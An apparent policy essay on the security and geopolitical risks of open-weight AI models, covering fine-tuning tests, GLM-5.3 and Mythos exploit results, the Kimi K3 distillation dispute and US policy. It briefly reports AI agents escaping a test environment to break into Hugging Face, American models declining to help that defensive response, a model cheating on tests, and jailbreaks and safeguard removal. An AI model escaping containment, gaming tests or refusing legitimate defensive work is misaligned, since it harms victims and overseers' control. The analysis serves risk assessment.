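The extra hacking training made little difference. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add slightly to the biological capabilities already public but would not significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

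The comparison with rival open models probably overstates the risk gpt-oss added, because the team did not give those models the same hostile training. But the tests may have understated the risk in other ways, since the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried putting the filtered biology documents back. An attacker can also apply better methods to the same weights years later, which no test before release can fully anticipate. Most of the biology tests measured harmless skills related to weapons work, so they could not show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory.

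Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged its own model by its own standards, without outside oversight. SecureBio helped with the testing, but OpenAI decided what level of risk was acceptable. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable test.

A second company, the American developer Thinking Machines, ran a similar test in 2026 on its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions offered no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond that of existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, though not all for the same risks. The company says that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open model.

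Both companies could publish because their models, even without safeguards, were no more than slightly ahead of what people could already download. A developer whose open model was well ahead of the others could not make that argument. It would need safeguards that last, or would have to show that defenders were ready. A government could ask for a worst-case test before a release, and the result would be easier to trust if someone other than the developer had set the pass mark.

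### Closed models fail too

Supporters of open release reply that closed models are not safe either. Users get round their safeguards with jailbreaks, requests worded so that the model answers when it should refuse. Rathi and Radford note that easy-to-find jailbreaks defeat even the filters around closed models, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes the same point about heavily protected models. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) shows that such filters can also fail when a provider lets customers fine-tune a closed model. The problem also occurs outside research. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, it emerged in September 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work.

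*Trojan-Speak* gives two reasons why a safeguard failure can be more serious in a closed model than in an open one. The best closed models reach dangerous abilities months before open models do, and customers can use them without owning any hardware. Someone who jailbreaks the newest closed model may therefore get better help than any open model could give. Any estimate of a release's marginal risk has to include that help in its baseline.

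A provider that discovers a jailbreak of its closed model can block it for every user at once, close the accounts involved and search its records for other victims or accomplices. The attacker then has to find another jailbreak and may leave evidence with each attempt. With an open model, one person can remove the refusals and share the result with everybody, and the developer cannot respond. A closed model's security advantage is probably greatest against long projects such as a network intrusion, which may take thousands of requests and give the provider many chances to notice. The advantage is smaller when the attacker needs only one good answer.

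A thief who copied a closed model's weights could do anything that someone who downloads an open model can do. But stealing a large, well-guarded file takes skill, and a government that managed it would have reasons to keep the copy to itself. Unless the thief published the weights, far fewer people would have them than after a public release.

Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a closed model's outputs, falls between jailbreaks and theft. The rival gains some of the closed model's abilities without its filters, and can then publish its own model's weights. Even if the provider cuts the rival off, it cannot undo what the rival's model has already learned. Keeping American models closed would therefore delay the spread of their abilities, but how long would depend partly on how well companies guard their weights and watch their customers.

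## What the cyber and biological evidence shows

A determined user can strip most safeguards from an open model, so the harm a release does to security depends mainly on what the model lets people do without those safeguards. Evidence may concern what the model can do, whether attackers use it, or how much damage it adds, and people on both sides of the debate often confuse the three.

Evidence of ability comes from tests in which a model carries out part of an attack. Evidence of use shows that real attackers have used the model, for example because investigators found its files on a seized computer. Evidence of added damage shows losses that would not have occurred without the release. Suppose police trace 100 break-ins to an open model, but the criminals would have carried out 70 of them anyway with ordinary tools or a stolen account for a closed model. The release then added 30 break-ins,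 minus any that defenders prevented with the same model. An estimate of marginal risk should include only this net figure, which is the hardest to determine.

The public record of misuse probably overrepresents closed models, because nobody keeps logs of how a private copy of an open model is used. A lack of known attacks using an open model is therefore weak evidence that attackers are not using it.

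### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Much of the recent argument about open models and hacking concerns how Z.ai's GLM-5.3 compares with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published, describes Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to do something the owner has not allowed, such as reading private files. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

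Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of building exploits. Both versions use the same base model, so the whole gain came from additional training after the main run. Z.ai reported that hacking ability grew faster than it had expected. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could train the published weights further in the same way.

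How close GLM-5.3 comes to Mythos depends on the test and the version of Mythos. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That difference would matter little to a patient attacker. If every attempt had an independent chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one working attack 72% of the time with GLM-5.3 and 78% of the time with Mythos. Real attempts are not fully independent, since some flaws will defeat a model every time. In Z.ai's own results, which compare GLM-5.3 with the later Mythos 5, the two models were about level at finding flaws, but GLM-5.3 was well behind at building exploits, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

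AsiaOne also reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind leading American systems. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, because a model published in late August can match the best closed model from April and still trail the closed models available in August. Whether GLM-5.3 "matches Mythos" therefore depends on the version of Mythos and the task.

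Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GLM-5.3 longer and more realistic assignments. Its 13 scenarios drew on real incidents and required the model to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but the scenarios were not identical.

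In another experiment, Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had seen much of this code in training, and code it reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted change without being good at finding flaws, so such a test overstates how well it would search unfamiliar software, such as a company's private code. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem may distort comparisons between models less than it distorts the scores themselves.

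Anthropic sells closed models and would gain commercially if governments came to see open ones as dangerous. But CAISI and Irregular also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model they had tested for cyber attacks. So the evidence that GLM-5.3 can carry out cyber attacks is good. The dispute over whether it matches Mythos Preview is becoming less important, because a newer open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has since performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

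### Epoch AI's test on unpatched browsers

An Epoch AI study, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), came closer to real conditions. It tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of the patch gap. Repairs to flaws in open-source programs often appear in the public code before users receive the updated program, and during this gap an attacker can study a repair to learn about the flaw.

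The team imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each of the six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, it gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only information that was public on the day of release. For all six versions, the model produced a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The service providers the team used, including Z.ai itself, never refused a request or blocked the work.

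A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, excluding preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research as a whole, which included building a realistic offline test environment and running preliminary trials. A criminal might skip some of that work, so a first success would probably cost something between the two amounts. Once an attacker has a working set-up, each further attack is cheap.

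The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, although the team spent around $100,000 on computing there too. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions needed a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which fixed it in the 27 October version. This should make similar attacks harder, and in this case an open model helped make the browser safer.

Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. Their study is evidence of what a model can do, and a working exploit is only one part of an attack. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, which reports similar experiments with Mythos Preview, points out that an attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But building the exploit used to be the step that depended most on scarce experts. Mythos Preview had built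 eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches when Anthropic could choose who used the model, whereas anyone can use GLM-5.3 to attempt the same kind of work.

To shorten the patch gap, Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they can distribute them, and distribute them sooner. Firefox and Chrome already publish updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

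### The October disclosures and the attacks of autumn 2026

In October 2026, researchers and companies announced so many critical software flaws that some people called the month "Black October". They included one nicknamed PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a service that companies use to store and develop code. Lambert describes this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise, and cites press reports that the specialists who respond to intrusions were under strain. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also paused withdrawals that month after a suspected theft of billions, but Lambert cautions that cryptocurrency firms suffered many large thefts long before these models existed.

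A disclosure is an announcement of a flaw, often with a repair attached, not an attack. A surge of disclosures may mean that defenders are searching harder with better tools. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in a single month. At the start of November, British officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using such flaws. But each published repair opens another patch gap, and organisations that are slow to update face more of these gaps at once.

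Three weeks later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps British organisations defend their networks, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software written for authorised security tests, in which AI agents look for weaknesses and try to break in. Some attacks put services out of action, and others gave intruders a foothold for later (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

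The attacks reported later in November do not contradict the officials' statement at the start of the month. The NCSC said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave attackers no ability they had previously lacked. AI had made the work faster, cheaper and more persistent, which can still increase the damage. If an attack costs a tenth of what it did, criminals can target small firms and clinics that were not worth the effort before.

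According to the NCSC, attackers combined the automated software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to AI companies' hosted models without permission. Because the NCSC names the two together, we cannot tell from its statement how much of the rise depended on open models. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights just before September, but it also fits the spread of the attack software. Without open models, some attackers would presumably have bought resold access instead. In that case, open models added to the damage only where resold access would have been too expensive, or where the provider would have noticed and cut it off.

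| Event | AI model involved | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's attacks on six Firefox versions | GLM-5.3 (open) | Ability |
| Espionage campaign that Anthropic documented | Claude (closed) | Use |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents (closed) | Ability, and damage that no attacker intended |
| Attacks the NCSC has observed since September 2026 | Open models and resold access, shares unknown | Use and some damage |
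| Disclosures of October 2026 | Shares of open and closed models unknown | More flaws found, by attackers or defenders |

Investigators have not traced any real attack in the table to a particular open model. The attacks they have clearly traced involve closed models, partly because the developers of those models have usage records.

### Whether an open Mythos would have been manageable

A few weeks before the October disclosures, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. He expected more incidents, but thought the result would look like existing trends speeding up rather than a sudden jump in danger. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level as Mythos and that, over a month after its release, little seemed to have changed. He also noted that people who feared disaster from such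 models had made a prediction that could now be checked against events.

Several people had forecast much worse in April. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, expected chaos because attackers would suddenly have exploits for nearly all software. Anthropic wrote more cautiously that if such abilities spread, the consequences "could be severe".

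On 30 October Lambert still largely stood by his prediction, but he was nervous about it and stressed that he was not an expert on cyber security. He regretted not having defined "fine", and gave more credit to those who had warned of a period of instability. He now expected an expensive, forced change in how companies build and update software. He pointed out that the Firefox exploit would harm people only if an attacker completed several further steps.

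Lambert was right that the release of GLM-5.3 had not caused an immediate collapse. But what happened in September is poor evidence of what would have happened in April, because by September Project Glasswing had given defenders nearly five months to find and repair flaws. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have had the model on the same day as defenders. Lambert's comparison therefore shows at most that a delayed open release was manageable in its first weeks, and it may even support those who wanted the delay.

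One reason to expect limited damage is that an open model adds less if attackers can find the same flaws with ordinary tools. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can find many of the same flaws without a model like Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed its own AI system outperformed Mythos in several tests. This argument is weaker for people who lack the skill to use those tools, the group Epoch AI imitated.

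The disagreement is also partly about what a society should tolerate. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that criminals will use open models and cause billions of dollars of damage, but treats this as a risk that people can monitor and respond to. It contrasts this with a takeover by a superintelligent AI, where clear evidence could come too late. The NCSC's reports fit this view, since the harm they describe has so far been visible and growing. The argument would fail if one attack shut down a power grid or a country's hospitals before anyone could adjust, and a record of small incidents can't rule out such an attack.

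### Whether defenders gain more

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that wide access to strong models helps defenders more than attackers. Both sides can use the same models, so the result depends on who adopts them faster and more effectively. Saxe says defenders are far more numerous, own far more computing power, and control the software under attack, which they can check with AI before releasing it. They also have more to gain from AI, because a skilled and well-funded team can already break into almost any organisation without it. Saxe adds that AI that can write convincing scam messages has been available for years and has not transformed crime.

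Saxe concludes that American companies should release stronger open models and also offer closed ones widely. He thinks that trying to stop the spread of these abilities would fail, and that attackers with open models would be only a few months behind anyway.

The evidence supports the point about control over software well where the software's makers are well organised. Mozilla repaired its flaw within weeks of the first attacks in Epoch AI's study, and Linux's developers made a thousand repairs in a month. But a repair only protects people who install it. The attacks the NCSC described exploited familiar weaknesses in organisations that had not taken basic precautions. Having many defenders elsewhere does not help a clinic whose only technician is busy. Saxe recognises this, and wants defenders to concentrate on out-of-date software, exposed administration pages and accounts protected only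 by a password.

The comparison between defenders and skilled attackers also leaves out unskilled attackers. A beginner may gain a great deal from GLM-5.3, whereas a team that can already enter any network gains little. Saxe worries in another article, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, that criminals with a private model could manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in with only occasional attention. The two articles are compatible, since a release may be dangerous in the short run and still leave defenders better off once they have adopted the same tools. How long that takes is an empirical question, and Saxe published the more optimistic article in July, before the autumn attacks.

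Saxe also expects attackers to avoid closed models, because providers monitor them. The NCSC's reference to illegal resellers suggests that some attackers use closed models anyway. This weakens the case against open models a little, because attackers would still have another source if open models were closed.

Much of the evidence that AI helps defence comes from closed models. The defenders in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview under Anthropic's supervision, and their 10,000 discoveries did not depend on any open release. Open models also have defensive uses. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. The network company Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models for the same purpose. Such models suit organisations that cannot afford to have a closed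 model read all their code.

The best-known example of defence with an open model comes from the hosting platform Hugging Face. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said it used the open model GLM-5.2 in its response after American models had declined to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such refusals are plausible, because a request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out.

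Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concluded that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also calls the incident a clear example of open models making defence easier. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI considers Delangue's claim overstated.

The incident shows that a defender may need, at short notice, a model that will not refuse. It is less clear that the model had to be open to everyone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations register to use their most capable models for security work. A defender that already had this access might have got equally good help from these models. But registration takes time and needs a company's approval, and in this case one of the companies deciding would have been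 the one whose agents were attacking. An organisation that keeps an open model on its own machines needs nobody's permission to use it in an emergency. Hugging Face's whole business depends on open models, so its account deserves the same caution as Anthropic's account of GLM-5.3.

### Biological risks

Evidence about biological weapons is thinner, and nearly all of it concerns what models can do or whether they will answer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models it was compared with. It also found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. Both results apply only to the model before anyone modifies it to remove its refusals.

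A model that answers more questions does not necessarily know more. The worst-case tests of gpt-oss and Inkling measured knowledge more directly, but they compared those models mainly with other AI models. To measure how much harm a model adds, researchers would also have to know what a determined person can achieve with textbooks, published papers and a search engine, and whether better answers lead to success in a laboratory.

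The September 2026 reports of possible biological weapons work concerned Claude, a closed model. Similar use of an open model run privately could easily go unnoticed, so the reports are weak evidence of which kind of model people attempting such work prefer.

Waiting for damage before acting would be especially dangerous in biology, because defenders cannot repair people as they repair software. When Mozilla fixes a flaw, it writes one repair and distributes it to Firefox's 200 million users at almost no cost. An updated browser is safe from that particular attack. If an attack gets through, the owner can disconnect the computer and restore its files from a backup.

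Scientists responding to a new pathogen have to develop a vaccine or drug and test it on people. Manufacturers then have to produce a dose for each person, and health workers have to deliver it. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year, which was extraordinarily fast, but most of the world waited longer for doses. Meanwhile, infected people spread the disease and some die. Defenders also gain less than they do in cybersecurity from using a model before attackers can. A model that finds a flaw in a program can often suggest a fix, but knowing that a virus could evade immunity does not protect anyone against it.

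The lag between closed and open models is therefore more useful for defense against cyberattacks than against biological threats. Four to seven months gave defenders time to find and repair thousands of software flaws. The same period is too short to develop and distribute most vaccines, so it would help mainly with measures already under way, such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, or getting DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders.

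Biological attackers also have to do slow physical work that a chatbot cannot do for them, and they need materials, equipment and practical skill. This gives governments places to intervene that have no close counterpart in hacking, where the whole attack can run on a computer. The need for physical work is also a reason not to treat a model's high score on written questions as a measure of how many people could build a weapon.

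Filtering the training data seems to work better for specialised biology than for hacking. A developer could therefore leave the most dangerous biology out of a model's training and still publish a model that is good at finding software flaws, once defenders have had time to use it.

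## Open models in the competition between the United States and China

Besides causing or preventing attacks, the release of open models may affect the balance of power between states. If governments and companies around the world build on Chinese models, China may gain influence that the United States would otherwise have had. The Trump administration took this view in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which said that open models had geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. The plan promised startups and academics better access to computing power and left decisions about release to developers. A year later, parts of the administration were considering measures against Chinese open models.

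### The dependence argument

The case for American open release has four steps:

1. Much of the world will build its AI systems on some open model.
2. The country that supplies the model gains influence over the people who build on it.
3. Chinese open models are ahead of American ones in ability and adoption.
4. If the United States restricts its own open models, more users will depend on Chinese ones, and American security will suffer.

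Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* supports the first step by arguing that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to train a leading model, and that many cannot afford to rely entirely on closed ones. They can adapt an open model to their own language and laws. This is plausible, but open models are only part of the market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in early 2026 that open models produced a quarter of the tokens that AI systems generate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Closed models, the best of which are American, produced the rest. The United States therefore has influence abroad even where it offers no leading open model.

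Good evidence supports the third step. Just Security reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, more than American models, and that developers have made over 200,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Downloads are a poor measure of adoption, because a hobbyist may download the same model many times while a bank may download it once and use it to serve a million customers. But Raschka's comparison of the models' abilities also puts China ahead.

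### The comparison with Huawei

The second step is the hardest to establish, because someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) examines this step by comparing Chinese models with the telephone networks that the Chinese company Huawei built around the world.

For two decades, Chinese state lenders financed Huawei's customers on terms that private rivals could not match. In 2006, Huawei's state-controlled competitor ZTE offered Ethiopia similar financing, with $1.5 billion in credit. Mobile subscriptions there grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it eventually split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. Replacing Chinese equipment has also been expensive for the United States. Congress first provided $1.9 billion to remove it from rural networks, but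 approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and six years later the work is unfinished. American officials had feared espionage, yet nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which China spied through a Huawei backdoor. Sharma concludes that China's power came from customers having to return to it for supplies.

She says the comparison fails for the weights themselves. The developer cannot switch off a downloaded model, and Washington cannot embargo the file or remove it as it could a radio mast. For now, users can also change supplier fairly easily. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and developers in Southeast Asia have deliberately built their regional models on a mixture of American and Chinese ones. A ministry that could retrain on an American model next quarter therefore depends little on China.

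The comparison works better for the products and services around the weights. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to attract customers to its cloud business. When DeepSeek released its latest model in the spring of 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. If a country's engineers, software and data centres all come to depend on Chinese products, switching will be much harder than downloading another model.

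Such a country would also want the next model. Its copy of Kimi K3 would keep working, but Moonshot published a much stronger successor just over three months after K3. According to Sharma, Chinese officials are reportedly considering export controls on the weights of the most advanced models, which would let them decide who gets the next model.

So far, this is evidence that China is trying to create dependence more than evidence that dependence exists. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. The United States evidently had more influence over Malaysia's choice than China did. Sharma wants the United States to compete by offering good open models with affordable computing and finance. She wrote in September that American labs treated open models as a side project. Meta's and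 Amazon's releases since then have made that less true, although governments still need money and hardware to run the models.

The conclusion in the fourth step therefore depends on the type of restriction. Under a ban on all American open releases, a foreign ministry that wanted a model under its own control would have to take a Chinese one or a weaker one from elsewhere. If the government instead delayed only American models more capable than any already public, Amazon and Meta could still publish models as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro and compete on price, language and trust. The United States would give up the chance to have the best open model during the delay but would keep its place in the market. The dependence argument is a strong objection to a general ban, but a fairly weak one to testing or briefly delaying the few most capable models.

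### What rivals gain from American releases

Open release also helps foreign competitors. They can fine-tune an American model for their own purposes, as researchers linked to the Chinese military did with an early version of Meta's Llama. They can also distil it, training their own models on its outputs, without the developer noticing. Publishing the weights reveals the model's architecture, and the technical report may explain how the developer trained it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a 2024 essay that adversaries could steal closed models anyway, but stealing a model is much harder than downloading one.

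How much a rival gains from an open model depends on the models it already has. Moonshot would learn little about building a stronger model from Amazon's Ergo, which scores below Moonshot's own model, Kimi. It would learn much more from the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model. Weaker Chinese developers could benefit from Ergo, but they can already download Kimi.

American and Chinese developers can also learn from each other's published research without access to model weights. Lambert gives an example in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. In late 2024, academics introduced Gated DeltaNet, a way for a model to handle long texts with less computation. Moonshot published a similar method and used it in Kimi K3, while Ai2 used Gated DeltaNet itself in one of its open models. Moonshot says that the new design and better training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning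 computing power into ability. A rule against publishing weights would not stop this exchange, and a rule against publishing research would also deprive American developers of what they learn from China.

### Kimi K3 and the distillation dispute

These arguments became urgent on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. The company said only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall. Lambert called K3 clearly the strongest open model so far and estimated that the gap had shrunk from six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

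Within days, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were reviving plans to discourage or block the use of Chinese models. Officials had considered four measures in 2025, but colleagues who worried about stifling innovation, some of whom had since left, stopped all of them. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could also sanction foreign developers that had stolen from American companies.

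| Measure | Who would have to change what they do |
|---|---|
| Putting the developer on the Entity List | Companies that supply it with American technology |
| Financial sanctions | Investors, banks and others that do business with it |
| Liability for American hosts | Cloud companies that offer Chinese models |
| Supply-chain rules | American companies that use Chinese models |
| A government security warning | Nobody by law, though cautious companies might stop using the models |

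The Entity List is a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that others need a licence to supply with American goods or technology. Listing a developer directly restricts what it can obtain, though Axios' source said it would also effectively cut off American access to the developer's models. Someone who already had a copy of Kimi K3 could keep running it under any of the five measures.

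On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. He also said the company had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, although American rules bar their sale to Chinese firms. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reports that Kratsios published no evidence and that Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. Kratsios accepted ordinary distillation as legitimate. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that officials treated distillation as theft when a company did it on an industrial scale through fraudulent accounts, evasion or breaches of the provider's terms.

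Some public evidence suggests distillation. One user found that K3 called itself Claude about one time in ten, and others noticed that its reasoning and opinions resembled Claude's, according to *On Kimi K3*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Bessent said that officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems. Training on web pages that contain Claude's answers can also produce a resemblance, so this evidence does not establish how much Moonshot copied or how it got the material.

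It is even less clear that distillation explains K3's quality. Lambert thinks it contributed relatively little. Gavin Leech, in a rough breakdown that Mowshowitz reprinted, attributes 15% of K3's unusually large gains on tests to distillation from Claude. Moonshot also had little time to use Fable 5 in particular. That model had been on sale for only about five weeks when Moonshot announced K3, and the US government had effectively forced it off the market for part of that time. Its outputs could have helped late in training, but Moonshot could hardly have built the whole model on them. Earlier versions of Claude may have contributed more.

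The allegation is a weak reason to restrict American open releases, since Fable 5 is a closed model. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot got what it needed through hosted access. Better customer checks and tighter chip controls would address that more directly than restrictions on open releases.

### The July letter

On 24 July, twenty-five companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets and tests. The companies acknowledged that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers can find flaws a single company would miss. They also argued that concentrating advanced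 AI in a few closed models creates single points of failure.

The letter does not mention China, although the dispute over Kimi K3 clearly prompted it. In one passage, the signatories asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unlawful copying, which they wanted the government to handle through narrower laws and contracts. Kratsios had drawn a similar distinction two days earlier.

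The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. Those that develop models, such as Meta and the French company Mistral, already published weights. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both mainly sell closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By 3 August there were more than 270 signatories, including Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identifies Anthropic as the only leading AI lab that declined to sign.

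Most of these positions fit the companies' commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, and these customers are valuable to it because Google and Amazon design their own chips. Replit, which builds its products on other firms' models, said in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) that Chinese competition could lower prices. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money from closed models and were preparing to sell shares to the public, so cheaper open models threaten them both.

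OpenAI's signature is therefore harder to explain by revenue alone. Forlini suggests that the company feared a government that would decide which models firms could sell. OpenAI had recently had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6, and it had seen them force Anthropic's models off the market. Signing was also easy, because the letter didn't commit anyone to publish anything. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. That accusation fits poorly with OpenAI's signature and with what Anthropic published three days after the letter.

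### Anthropic's and Dean Ball's reasons

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open models. Anthropic regards open models without dangerous abilities as a public good. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for lasting military superiority or repression. This danger does not depend on whether that government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army.

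Amodei's second fear is misuse, especially for cyber and biological attacks. Open models may well be riskier because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. This is a strong objection to most of the measures in the table, and Amodei's company raises it even though it would profit from them.

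Amodei asked instead for stricter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His case for chip controls assumes that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Kimi K3 is consistent with this, since it was behind the best American models, but it shows how close a developer can get with less computing power. Lambert adds that Chinese labs have obtained a meaningful amount of computing power by getting around the controls. By contrast, Huang, whose company Nvidia would like to sell more chips in China, argues that shutting the country out only encourages it to build its own technology.

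Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its claims about competition and customers' control. But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted models tested before release to settle the question case by case. Tests can show what a model enables an attacker to do, but tests alone cannot show how quickly hospitals and software companies will use it to protect themselves.

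Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House before joining OpenAI, started a separate argument with a post about Kimi K3. He predicted that the administration would discourage the use of Chinese models by creating legal uncertainty. For example, a central bank bulletin about possible backdoors might be enough to make regulated companies avoid the models. Many readers thought Ball was recommending this approach, though Mowshowitz, who reprinted the post, says that Ball opposed a ban.

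Ball objected on economic grounds that strong open models reduce the profits that pay for more advanced ones. If nobody can earn enough from selling AI, he argued, the state will end up providing it as a public service, an outcome he called "full AI communism". Lambert agrees that open models will cut the closed labs' profits and slow their investment, but considers this good for society because it spreads the technology more widely and leaves more time to deal with new abilities.

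Ball wrote that models like K3 make the world slightly more dangerous, though not enough for most people to notice. In a follow-up he said he had long supported open models, including through his work in government. He thought that publishing the most advanced weights was not yet too dangerous but was getting close to that point, and that a major technical advance in safety could change this. He expected governments to be less tolerant of the risk than he was.

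### What the administration did

By early December 2026, the administration appears to have imposed none of the five measures on Moonshot. Before Kimi K3, a panel of officials from several departments had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

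In August the White House completed a voluntary framework under which American developers can submit closed models to the government before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework expressly does not restrict open models after release, and that policy on Chinese models remained unsettled. A national security technology strategy published the same month listed 15 critical areas of technology, including cryptocurrency, but did not mention open weights (Stan, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, 2026). The 2025 Action Plan supported open models, but that support had not become a clear strategy for competing with Chinese ones.

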